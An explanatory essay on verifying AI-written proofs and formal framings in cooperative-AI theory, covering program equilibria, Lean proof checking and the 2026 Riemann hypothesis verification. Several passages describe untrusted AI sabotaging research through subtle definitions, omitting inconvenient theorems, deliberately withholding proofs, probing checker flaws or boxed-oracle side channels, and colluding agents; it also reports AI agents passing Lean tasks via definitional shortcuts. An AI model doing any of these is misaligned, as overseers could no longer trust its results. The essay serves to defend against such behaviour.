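# Checking AI-produced proofs and AI-produced framings in cooperative-AI theory

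## The parts of a result in cooperative-AI theory

Cooperative-AI theory is the mathematical and conceptual study of how AI agents can cooperate and avoid damaging conflict. It takes most of its tools from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do, and many of its results are theorems. Once a theorem's statement and proof are written in a suitable formal language, a computer can check the proof the same way whether it came from a professor or from an AI that nobody has reason to trust. But someone has to judge the definitions, because no program can settle whether a mathematical "agent" that "reads" its opponent's code resembles the machines people worry about.

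### What the theory is for

The field is motivated by the worry that AI systems that each do their own job tolerably well may still produce a disaster together. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones index dropped by about 9% and high-frequency trading algorithms played a major part. In a talk of the same title, Conitzer (2023) describes a more harmless case, in which two Amazon sellers used algorithms to price the same biology book. One seller set its price just below the other's, the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's, and the price climbed to $24 million.

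Giving each system good goals does not remove the problem. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two agents that jointly provide a service. Each picks a quality from 0 to 7, and the lower of the two determines the quality of the service. Each agent values that overall quality, plus a bonus of 4 for picking the lower number (2 if they tie). If both pick 7, each gets 9, but either could get 10 by dropping to 6. The same incentive to go one lower exists at every level above 0. The only stable outcome is for both to pick 0, which gives each agent 2, although both care mostly about quality.

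*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, has the more ambitious aim of preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation, such as destructive conflict and coercion, among AI systems powerful enough to transform the world. Existing theory may not be enough for this, because machines may be able to commit themselves to a course of action, modify themselves and model one another in ways that people cannot. Cooperation is also not always desirable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists collusion as a failure alongside conflict and miscoordination, because people want agents to compete in some settings, such as markets.

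### The Prisoner's Dilemma and CliqueBot

The standard model of failed cooperation is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. With the payoffs that Conitzer and Oesterheld use (player 1's first), it looks like this:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

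Player 1 gets one more point by defecting, whether player 2 cooperates (4 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). The same holds for player 2. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player such that no player gains by changing strategy alone, and mutual defection is the only one here. Yet both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 points each instead of 1. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off, but neither player can bring it about alone.

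In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each player submit a computer program instead of choosing an action directly. The programs can read each other's text, and they then pick the actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game of choosing programs, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. R. P. McAfee and J. V. Howard described it in the 1980s. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues named it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), because it cooperates only with the clique of its own copies. If both players submit CliqueBot, they cooperate and are in equilibrium, so cooperation can be stable in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once.

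### The five parts

A result in cooperative-AI theory consists of a question, a model with its definitions, a formal statement, a proof and an interpretation. These parts differ a good deal in how they can be checked.

**The question.** Can self-interested players cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma if their programs can read each other? Checking this question means asking whether the answer would matter and whether such situations arise. Conitzer and Oesterheld offer an imagined case in which two charitable funds, run by open-source AI, each have $10,000 left to spend. Each dollar that either fund spends against global warming gives both funds 2 units of value, while each dollar that a fund spends on cleaning its own town's streets gives that fund alone 3 units. If both spend on the climate, each ends with 40,000 units; if both clean streets, each ends with 30,000. If one cleans streets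 while the other spends on the climate, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000. The funds therefore face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each can read the other's code.

The case makes the question reasonable, though other questions are also worth asking. Clifton observes that such simple games model many interactions badly. For example, states on the edge of war have private information about their strength and can negotiate for a long time. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) raises the general problem by asking mathematicians which of the theorems they might prove deserve the effort. Answering that requires an argument about what matters, which a calculation cannot replace.

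**The model and definitions.** "Programs that read each other" can be formalized in many ways, so Tennenholtz had to specify the details. His programs contain no loops, so every one of them halts, and a player who submits a faulty program suffers a heavy penalty. CliqueBot compares programs only as text, ignoring what they do. A computer can help check some of this, such as whether every permitted pair of programs produces an action, but it can't determine whether these are the right programs to permit.

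The strongest assumption is that each program has complete and accurate information about the other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) calls this a strong assumption, since in practice an agent may be able to query another model but not inspect its internals. Even full access to the code may not be enough. Clifton imagines two robots that play by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's program, but neither can verify that the program's output actually moves the other robot's finger. The theorem still holds, because the model treats a program's output as its action, but the example weakens the case that the model describes robots.

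**The formal statement.** *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) states in one line that the pair of exact-copy programs is a Nash equilibrium and yields mutual cooperation. Checking this part means checking its fidelity, which is whether it means the same as the informal claim. Someone has to read the statement and every definition it relies on, and compare them with that claim.

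A small omission can ruin a theorem's statement. Without the second half of that line, the theorem would be only that the Prisoner's Dilemma has a program equilibrium. This would still be true and easy to prove because, as Duclaux and colleagues point out, two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. But it would have nothing to do with cooperation. Levine describes the same kind of failure in a hypothetical proving tool, which returns a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician wanted.

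The **proof** takes a few lines. If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits any other program, the texts no longer match, so the remaining CliqueBot defects. The most anyone can get against a defector is 1, which is less than 3, so neither player gains by switching alone.

Checking here is mechanical. People or AIs write statements and proofs in a proof assistant, which is software such as Lean, and a small core program called the kernel checks every step and accepts or rejects the proof. Duclaux and colleagues formalized their theory of code-reading programs in Lean, and its kernel checked the outcomes they report. Readers of such a proof don't need to know who or what wrote it.

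**The interpretation.** The natural reading, that AI agents will cooperate once they can see each other's code, holds up poorly when one checks which assumptions it relies on and what happens in similar cases. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that a trivial change to one copy, such as an added comment, is enough to make the programs defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues expect a population of differently written CliqueBots to end up in something like all-out war between cliques. The two charitable funds would probably run different code, because each program would have parts specific to its fund's causes, and Conitzer and Oesterheld accordingly rate the equilibrium's practical relevance as limited.

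A second problem, which better programs would not solve, is that very different outcomes can be equilibria. Tennenholtz also proved that program equilibria can produce any payoffs the players could reach by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random, as long as each gets at least what it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent, which is 1 in the table above. In one such equilibrium, player 1 always cooperates while player 2 defects two times in three, for average payoffs of 1 and about 3.67. Readable code therefore makes fair cooperation, this kind of exploitation, and mutual defection all possible, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one over the others.

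Whether cooperation would be desirable also depends on how the game is interpreted. Duclaux and colleagues study the same game but treat cooperation as the bad outcome. Their players are AI agents that are supposed to check on one another. Each is tempted to report the other, and mutual cooperation means that neither does. Under that interpretation, the same mathematics describes CliqueBot as a way for agents to collude.

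### Fidelity and adequacy

Fidelity concerns the step from the informal claim to the formal statement. Adequacy concerns the step before it, whether the informal claim and its definitions capture the real problem. A result can have either one without the other. The one-line statement about exact copies is faithful, since it means what people say when they explain CliqueBot in words. Its adequacy depends on the purpose. It is adequate for refuting the common belief that rational players must defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because one counterexample is enough. It is inadequate as a design for AI-run charities because it requires identical text, which is not a flaw in the proof. Later work addressed this objection by changing the program, for example to one that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

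The following sections use "framing" to mean the choice of question, model, assumptions and definitions, and the interpretation of the resulting theorem. The main question about a framing is whether it is adequate. Mistakes in framing can do harm. Clifton warns that naive use of idealized models of rationality may do more harm than good, and cites the argument that some formal work on Cold War strategy did so.

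### When an AI supplies the parts

An untrusted AI is one whose output may be wrong, by mistake or by intent, and so cannot be accepted on the AI's word. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to give AI assistants open conceptual questions as part of its agenda on safe Pareto improvements (changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were). It expects to have trouble telling which tasks it can trust the assistants with, because conceptual work is hard to verify quickly. It distinguishes between unambiguous mistakes, arguments that look compelling but have subtle flaws, and deliberate sabotage.

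An AI that makes mistakes might swap two payoffs in the CliqueBot result, so that the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a careful reader would notice. An AI that produces plausible but flawed work might summarize the theorem as "agents that can read each other's code will cooperate", which sounds right but leaves out the need for identical text and all the other equilibria. An AI that misleads on purpose could write the same sentence, or pick a definition whose flaw it expects its reviewers to miss. These differences hardly matter for the proof, since the kernel rejects an invalid step whatever the motive behind it. They matter a great deal for the framing, because a deceptive AI, unlike one that makes honest mistakes, can put errors where people are least likely to look.

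The Center is not very worried about sabotage in its own subject, safe Pareto improvements, because they benefit every party and so give a misaligned AI no clear reason to spoil the research. This reasoning seems fair for that subject, but it does not extend to the whole field, because an AI could well have a stake in what people believe about collusion among AIs.

Proofs are becoming easier to produce. Levine reports that the work of Duclaux and colleagues includes an automated pipeline that writes the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. Leaving proofs to AI so that researchers can spend their time on framing assumes that people are better than AI at choosing framings, or at least good at noticing when an AI has chosen a bad one, and neither is obviously true.

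## How a proof from an untrusted AI is checked

Handing a proof over to an AI is only reasonable if people can check the result without relying on the AI. Proof assistants make this possible. In November 2026, the Lean community used the Lean proof assistant to check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that is far too long for anyone to read. The same procedure would work for a theorem about cooperating programs.

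### From a statement to a verdict

A person first settles the exact statement to be proved. In Lean, they can do this with a short "challenge" file containing the theorem and a placeholder for the proof. The file should depend only on Mathlib, the Lean community's large shared library of definitions and theorems. In the *Zulip Chat Archive*, a record of Lean users' discussions, one contributor recommends such files because they provide a clear target. Without one, people can get stuck arguing over whether the author of a supposed proof changed the statement or assumed extra axioms.

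The AI then searches for a proof, and checking that proof doesn't require knowing how the AI found it. In September 2026, dozens of agents running Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it in 11 days*, they proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them. The roughly 800 unused theorems didn't affect the check.

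The AI returns source code full of abbreviations and calls to automated routines. A large component of Lean, the elaborator, translates this code into a minimal logical language, and the much smaller kernel checks the translation one inference at a time. The Spanish technology site Xataka, in *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla*, compares the kernel to an auditor who knows nothing about the business and checks only whether the books balance. Because the kernel checks the elaborator's output, most of Lean's code doesn't have to be trusted. If the elaborator garbles a proof, the kernel rejects the result.

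Acceptance by the kernel means that the theorem follows from some axioms, so one also has to know which. A Lean command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, however indirectly. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three:

- two statements that imply each other count as equal (`propext`);
- one may pick an element from any collection that has one (`Classical.choice`);
- when one sorts objects into classes, related objects give the same class (`Quot.sound`).

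Anything else on the list needs an explanation. Any placeholder the author left for a missing step appears there, as does any convenient assumption.

The last step is to compare the theorem that the AI proved with the one in the challenge file. Comparing their names is not enough, because an author can name any theorem "Riemann hypothesis". A program called comparator checks that the two statements and the definitions they rely on match. Anthropic calls it the standard validation tool. The *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, a contest run by Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, accepts any correct solution that passes comparator, even if its code is unreadable.

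The comparison shows only that two formal statements agree, not that the person who wrote the challenge wrote what they meant. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* describes an example. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow. Independent checkers accepted it, but mathematicians disputed whether it answered the original question.

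### Why checking is easier than finding

Checking a proof can take far less work than finding one, just as multiplying two numbers is easier than factoring their product. Multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 by hand is enough to show that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime, but finding those two factors by hand takes a very long time. Suppose that a proof has ten possible next steps at every point and that the shortest proof takes fifty steps. A blind search may have to try up to 10⁵⁰ sequences, while a checker examines fifty steps. Good mathematicians and good AI systems avoid most of the dead ends, but no program can determine for every mathematical statement whether a proof of it exists. The checker doesn't have to search for a proof, because the author has already chosen every step.

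If a proof checker is sound, the author's motives don't affect whether its kernel accepts a proof. But if the checker has a flaw, a dishonest AI could search for it, whereas an honest one would only hit it by accident. This is a good reason to use several checkers on a proof from an untrusted AI, even where one would be enough for a colleague's proof.

Human referees do much worse on long proofs. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years checking it and, according to Xataka, said they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then began a project to check the proof by computer, which ran from 2003 to 2014.

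### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which assigns a complex number to every complex number except 1. The function's zeros (the points where it equals 0) govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that all the zeros, apart from those at the negative even integers, have real part 1/2.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude for about six weeks and released a proof on 20 November 2026. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge admitted publishing it before mastering much of the mathematics around it. So nobody, including Alpöge, could vouch for the proof on the basis of having understood all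 of it.

One day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. They applied four criteria: the statement is right, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published these criteria on 12 November, before Alpöge released the proof, so nobody could have tailored them to it.

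**The statement** of the Riemann hypothesis was the easy part, because it was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they formalized the theory of the zeta function and a statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The article appeared in July 2025, more than a year before Alpöge and Claude began, so the AI did not help decide what would count as the Riemann hypothesis. Specialists in Lean and in number theory had also examined the definition.

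Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis fits on one line. For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The negative even numbers are the trivial zeros. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib's contributors gave it an artificial one. The condition s ≠ 1 excludes that value. A reader of a formal statement has to check small details like this.

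The release contained four further theorems, including a version of the hypothesis for a wider family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, shows that a file in the release defines these four statements. Because those definitions arrived with the proof, someone has to read them with more suspicion than the one that came from Mathlib.

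Compiling the code mostly required computing power. Dozens of people did it, and all of them obtained the same exported proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of the checks, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He also compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files used in the build with the official copies and found them identical byte for byte, which rules out secret changes to the library on which the statement rests.

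Two separately written programs checked **the match with the statement**. Members of the community wrote a challenge file that contained the hypothesis and imported only Mathlib. Comparator and the comparison mode of con-leche both found that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in that file. Sutherland ran con-leche on all five theorems. The challenge came to 51,692 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like), which shows how much a one-line statement can depend on.

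**The validity of the proof** took the most machinery. Sutherland's audit showed that the five theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a separate audit and also found those three axioms and no placeholder, according to Báo Mới's *AI hỗ trợ giải bài toán 167 năm* (2026). Lean's own kernel accepted every module. Several other checkers then went through the proof:

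| Checker | Result in Sutherland's log on 20 November | Time |
|---|---|---|
| nanoda, a kernel written in the language Rust | accepted the full exported proof | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche | accepted all 1,468,418 declarations | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | accepted all 175,187 modules | not listed |

Checking the proof of a problem that had been open for 167 years took a little over three minutes. Five modules contained computations so long that lean4lean stopped at its default limit, but they passed once Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche and of a related checker, con-ron, returned no result because they did not support one of the constructions in the proof. A newer version of con-leche supported it. These interruptions are not evidence against the proof, because the checkers stopped without finding an error.

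Lean is also a programming language, and compiling a Lean file can execute commands that its author put there. If the author is untrusted, those commands could harm the computer or corrupt any verdict it reports. The community therefore exported the proof to a file of about 61.6 gigabytes that lists definitions and inferences and contains nothing to execute. They ran the checkers on that file, so the checkers did not have to run Alpöge's code. Even if hostile code had tampered with the file during export, the file would still have had to contain a valid proof of the statement in the challenge file to pass, and other people had written the challenge file separately.

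None of this explains why the hypothesis is true. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, thought the proof very likely correct but observed that no human yet understood it. Rubinstein has begun writing an explanation in ordinary mathematical language, which is already 164 pages long.

### What one still has to trust

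A bug in Lean's kernel could let a false proof through. Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* acknowledges, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to turn up in two of them. A false proof would have to exploit a flaw in every version to pass them all. The versions aren't fully independent, though, because their programmers could all misread the same rule, and then checking a proof with several of them would help less.

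Checking a proof with another implementation does not help if Lean's logic contains a contradiction, because every correct implementation would contain it too. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore value con-leche and con-ron, which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem. Those proofs assume set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, so a skeptic now has to doubt either set theory or the checking of those two proofs. Similarly, if the three axioms contradicted one another, much of Mathlib would be worthless, along with any proof of the Riemann hypothesis that used them.

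Running more checkers can't catch a wrong definition, because they only confirm that the proof is valid for the theorem as stated. People gain confidence in a definition by reading it and using it. Loeffler and Stoll used their formal theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, and that proof would probably have failed somewhere if the basic definitions had been badly wrong. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Sutherland also tested whether the new theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Both are good tests for the zeta function because mathematicians already know a lot about it, but a new definition of "agent" or "bargaining" has no comparable set of known results to check it against.

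A faulty or compromised computer could report that a checker had accepted a proof when it hadn't. Repeating the check on other people's computers removes most of this risk, and ENTER.CO describes a rebuild on a machine with no network connection that reproduced the exported proof exactly. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so an AI from the company whose model found the proof also helped to test it. Anyone who seriously suspects Claude of dishonesty should discount the log of those checks somewhat, but they can repeat the checks themselves. Sutherland published the commands and the files, with digital fingerprints that show whether the files have been changed. The main check needs about 100 gigabytes of memory, which is within reach of most universities.

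### An AI that may only prove theorems

The idea of accepting only checkable proofs from a dangerous AI predates AI systems that can prove hard theorems. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* leads up to it through a dialogue between Alice and Bob. (Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory is a standard set of axioms for mathematics.) Alice wants to make an AI safe by letting it only answer questions. Bob objects that its answers could still do harm, so Alice puts the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon, then inside layers of simulation, then cuts its answers to a few bits. Bob keeps finding gaps. The AI might, for example, convey something by the timing of its answers or choose answers that steer events in its favour.

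Alice finally proposes that the AI may output only proofs of theorems that people have chosen in advance. A verifier would read each proof, output 0 or 1, and then be destroyed. Bob agrees that this might be safe but objects that the AI would then be useless.

Alice suggests asking the AI about the Riemann hypothesis. Bob asks how the answer would save the world, a question that is still relevant after the events of 2026. Bob's main argument is that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked on the theory of safe AI, hardly ever had an exact theorem that lacked only a proof. Most of their work was coming up with the theorem. Bob guesses that a theorem-proving AI would have put some areas of mathematics decades ahead, but the institute's own field only a week or a month ahead.

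That guess looks too low for cooperative-AI theory, at least once the definitions are settled. A researcher who has defined a new class of programs will want to know whether two of them are in equilibrium, which payoffs they can reach, and whether the result survives a small change in the game. These questions are exact, and a bare yes or no to each would save weeks. Bob also asks whether a result saves the world, a test that very little research in any field would pass. But the objection holds for the stage before the definitions exist, where most of the difficulty described in the previous section lies.

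Letting the AI suggest theorems as well is the obvious remedy, but Bob expects trouble from it, because an AI could hide something harmful in a framework it proposes for building AI, even if its proof of a theorem about that framework is valid. Yudkowsky's design also differs from current practice in that nobody ever reads the proof. Alpöge published all of his, and keeping the file inert protects only the computers that check it, not the people who study it. That hardly seems to matter in number theory, but it could matter more for a theory that its readers intend to build into machines.

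### What a perfect checker leaves to the AI

Suppose the checker has no flaws and an AI can prove ten theorems relevant to some question. The AI can present any of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets of these theorems, including the empty one, and the checker will accept every one.

An AI could mislead readers by reporting only some of the relevant true theorems. If asked whether readable code helps agents cooperate, it could report the theorem that two CliqueBots cooperate in equilibrium but omit Tennenholtz's theorem that the same setting also allows equilibria in which one player exploits the other. A reader who saw only the CliqueBot theorem would be too optimistic. An AI could also report only Tennenholtz's theorem to make people distrust open-source agents.

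Omissions are hard to catch because they leave nothing to check. In August 2026 Anthropic asked Claude for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude did not find one and returned a different theorem. Three months later Claude and Alpöge had the proof. There is no reason to think that Claude was holding back in August, and the simple explanation is that it could not yet prove the hypothesis. But an AI that could prove it and chose not to would have left the same evidence. Asking for a disproof as well does not help much, since an AI can withhold that too, and some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms.

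People can keep some control over what gets proved by choosing the theorems themselves. In Lean FRO's Tau Ceti project, mathematicians choose the targets, AI agents write the proofs, and AI reviewers judge each contribution against published criteria. The agents can't steer the research by proposing convenient theorems, but they could still fail on purpose at particular targets. Giving the same list to an AI from another developer would make this harder to hide.

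## Errors a proof checker cannot catch

Even if people choose which theorems an AI should prove, somebody has to write each one in a formal language, and a mistake at that step can pass every check in the previous section. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) illustrates this with Fermat's last theorem, which states that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians reading this take the natural numbers to start at 1, but in Lean they start at 0, which allows the counterexample 0³ + 1³ = 1³. An AI that overlooked this difference could return a certified proof that the theorem is false.

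Nobody would believe it, because mathematicians already know the theorem is true. A similar error in a theorem about new bargaining programs would be much harder to notice.

### True theorems about the wrong thing

If nothing satisfies a theorem's conditions, the theorem is true whatever its conclusion is, and logicians call it vacuous. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a vacuous theorem in CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems in Lean. The formal version of the problem required that no number below N be a period of a certain sequence. But zero is below N, and shifting a sequence by zero places never changes it, so no sequence met the condition and a prover could "solve" the problem without doing any combinatorics.

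A statement can also cover the wrong domain, as in the Fermat example. This happens easily in Lean because of artificial values like the one for the zeta function at 1. In the natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 and 2 ÷ 0 both equal 0. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (Clason, Helin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a Lean library that AI agents wrote on inverse problems, which involve working out a cause from indirect measurements. One lemma was that if a finite-dimensional space U has a smaller dimension than V, then V contains a nonzero vector at right angles to everything in U. The agents measured dimension with a library function that returns 0 for infinite-dimensional spaces. The formal lemma was still true and its proof was valid, but it no longer covered any infinite-dimensional V, because no U can have a dimension below 0.

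A missing assumption usually makes a statement too strong, and therefore false. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, found a published theorem that bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ but does not exclude ℓ = 1, where the logarithm is 0. AI systems often make this mistake. *MathlibLemma* (2026) attributes 25 of the 31 failures in an audit of AI-written Lean statements to missing conditions. But a sound checker will never accept a proof of a false statement, so the errors that get certified are those that leave the statement true but empty or weaker than intended.

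A proof checker will accept a proof of a theorem whose conclusion is weaker than intended. One benchmark problem asked for a proof of an inequality and the cases where equality holds, but the Lean version kept only the inequality. Definitions create more opportunities for such errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a group of AI agents that got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof. Lean's list of the axioms a proof uses does not reveal such a shortcut, because a definition changes the theorem's meaning without adding an axiom.

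### A game in which everyone must cooperate

The same thing can happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Let P be the set of permitted programs, and let u(p, q) be the payoff to a player who submits p against q. A pair (p, q) is a program equilibrium if u(p′, q) ≤ u(p, q) and u(q′, p) ≤ u(q, p) for all p′ and q′ in P. Suppose P contains only one program, which always cooperates. Both players submit it and get 3. Neither can switch to another program, so both conditions reduce to 3 ≤ 3.

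This proves that the Prisoner's Dilemma has a program equilibrium with mutual cooperation, and the same words could describe the CliqueBot theorem. Lean would accept the proof, and Comparator would accept the statement if the challenge file used the same definition of P. But the theorem shows nothing about cooperation, because P gives the players no alternative to cooperating. The same proof would work if the payoff for mutual cooperation were −100 instead of 3. If P also contained a program that always defects, the pair would no longer be in equilibrium, because a player who switched to that program would get 4.

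A reasonable-sounding definition can make a theorem as trivial as one about a set with one member, but the triviality is harder to notice. Suppose an AI proposes to study "harmless" programs, which never choose an action that leaves the opponent with less than the other action would. In this game, defecting always leaves the opponent with 3 points fewer (0 instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates, 1 instead of 4 if it defects), so harmless programs always cooperate. There are infinitely many of them, and some may analyse the opponent's code at length before they cooperate. A theorem that harmless programs can sustain cooperation in equilibrium would look like a discovery, although the definition already guarantees that they cooperate.

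### How common these errors are

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used Lean benchmarks in 13 versions, about 10,000 problems. They wrote programs that search for suspicious patterns, such as a division where nothing rules out a zero divisor, and report a pattern only if they can't prove it harmless. Other programs look for counterexamples and contradictory conditions. The programs produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a certificate that a computer can check. These counts don't give the share of defective problems, because several versions are copies of one another, so one defect may count several times, and because the programs can't detect a formal statement that is sound but differs from what the problem asked.

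People find such statements hard to judge too. One of the audit's examples of a missing condition is a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version omits the assumption that a space is finite-dimensional. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this condition essential, but the result holds without it given the axiom of choice, which is standard in Lean.

Formal statements can be wrong even when experts prepare them more carefully than benchmark problems, which are often produced in bulk. Browning and colleagues spent ten months formalizing the main theorems of 50 recent papers by hand, and reviewed each statement in depth. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for mistakes. The models found errors in 11 of the 50 formalizations. In 7 other cases, they found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

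AI reviewers have also missed errors that people caught. *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) describes a Lean library for statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a system trained on a sample will do on new data. People designed the proof strategies and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the proofs, about 30,000 lines over roughly 500 supervised hours. Three false statements survived several rounds of the AI judging its own work. In one, the AI used a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve that could rise above the rectangle. The AI kept leaving placeholders for the proofs and suggesting ever larger rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples. It never proved any of the three statements, so the errors wasted effort but produced no false theorem.

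*Just Type It in Isabelle!* (Kappelmann, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs that went through although the statements were wrong. Isabelle is another proof assistant, and the task concerned an algorithm that decides which type labels Isabelle must print so that it can read its own output back correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the theory on paper, and a second agent running the same model formalized it. The first formalization contained no gaps, but human reviewers found that it proved the two main theorems only in an abstract setting and never applied them to the algorithm's actual output. The agent corrected this. It also claimed to cover any order of processing the labels but covered only one fixed order, and this mismatch remained in the final version even though reviewers pointed it out repeatedly. In an earlier draft on paper, the theorem that the algorithm prints no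 unnecessary labels was vacuous.

Clason and colleagues report a milder case. The Moore–Penrose inverse gives the best approximate solution to an equation that may have no exact one. It is defined only for some inputs and is linear on those. The agents wrote a function for all inputs that returns 0 where the inverse is undefined, and left linearity to separate lemmas. An AI reviewer accepted this. The definition was awkward rather than false, but every later use of it needed an extra condition, and repairing it took several hours of computing.

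The AI reviews in that project also gave different results from round to round. Claude Opus 5 judged that 17 of the library's 224 entries did not match their informal versions. After the researchers gave each statement its own file, Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the library three times and found one mismatch. Either the new layout or the newer model could explain the difference. The studies by Zhang and Kappelmann used older models, which mostly reviewed their own work, so those studies are weak evidence about what current models would miss in statements written by someone else.

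### Tests for a formal statement

To show that a theorem is not vacuous, one can **prove that some object meets its conditions**. Clason and colleagues used an ordinary program to generate 503 such tasks. For each statement, AI agents had to prove that its conditions hold in some case and fail in another. This exposed a problem in a textbook theorem about reconstructing an unknown x from noisy data. The theorem assumes that the error never exceeds

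c · δ^(ν/(ν+1)) · ρ^(1/(ν+1)),

where δ is the noise level, ρ limits the size of x, and c and ν are fixed. It assumes this for every positive ρ. The case x = 0 is within every such limit, so as ρ shrinks towards 0 the permitted error for x = 0 shrinks to 0 as well. The method must therefore return exactly 0 whenever the data are no larger than the noise, and standard methods don't do that. Yet the textbook states that every method it considers meets the assumption, and Clason's own lecture notes relied on the theorem. The results that the notes derived from it are true, but they need different proofs.

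The agents had at first passed this test with a trivial example, in which the quantity to reconstruct is always zero. The problem emerged only when the researchers demanded non-trivial examples, and an untrusted AI would have every reason to offer trivial ones. The test would also miss the faulty lemma about dimensions, which holds for many finite-dimensional spaces, and the harmless programs, since such programs exist.

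**Small cases** can catch both. Trying one infinite-dimensional V shows that the lemma no longer applies to it. For a new class of programs, a reader can check whether it contains the standard examples. The harmless programs exclude CliqueBot, which defects against strangers, so a reader should ask what else the definition excludes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a benchmark problem that gives x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ as the solution to x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, with u = y − 2x. Setting x = 0 and y = 1 solves the equation and makes u equal to 1, but no whole number n makes (2 + √3)ⁿ equal to √3. The stated solution has x and u swapped.

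*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) recommends changing one condition or constant at a time and running the check again. If the proof still works after a change that should matter, the theorem doesn't depend on that condition or constant. Replacing 3 with −100 in the one-program game is one such test. The paper also suggests checking both readings of an ambiguous claim. For Fermat's last theorem, one version would allow zero and the other would exclude it, and the opposite answers would show that the choice matters.

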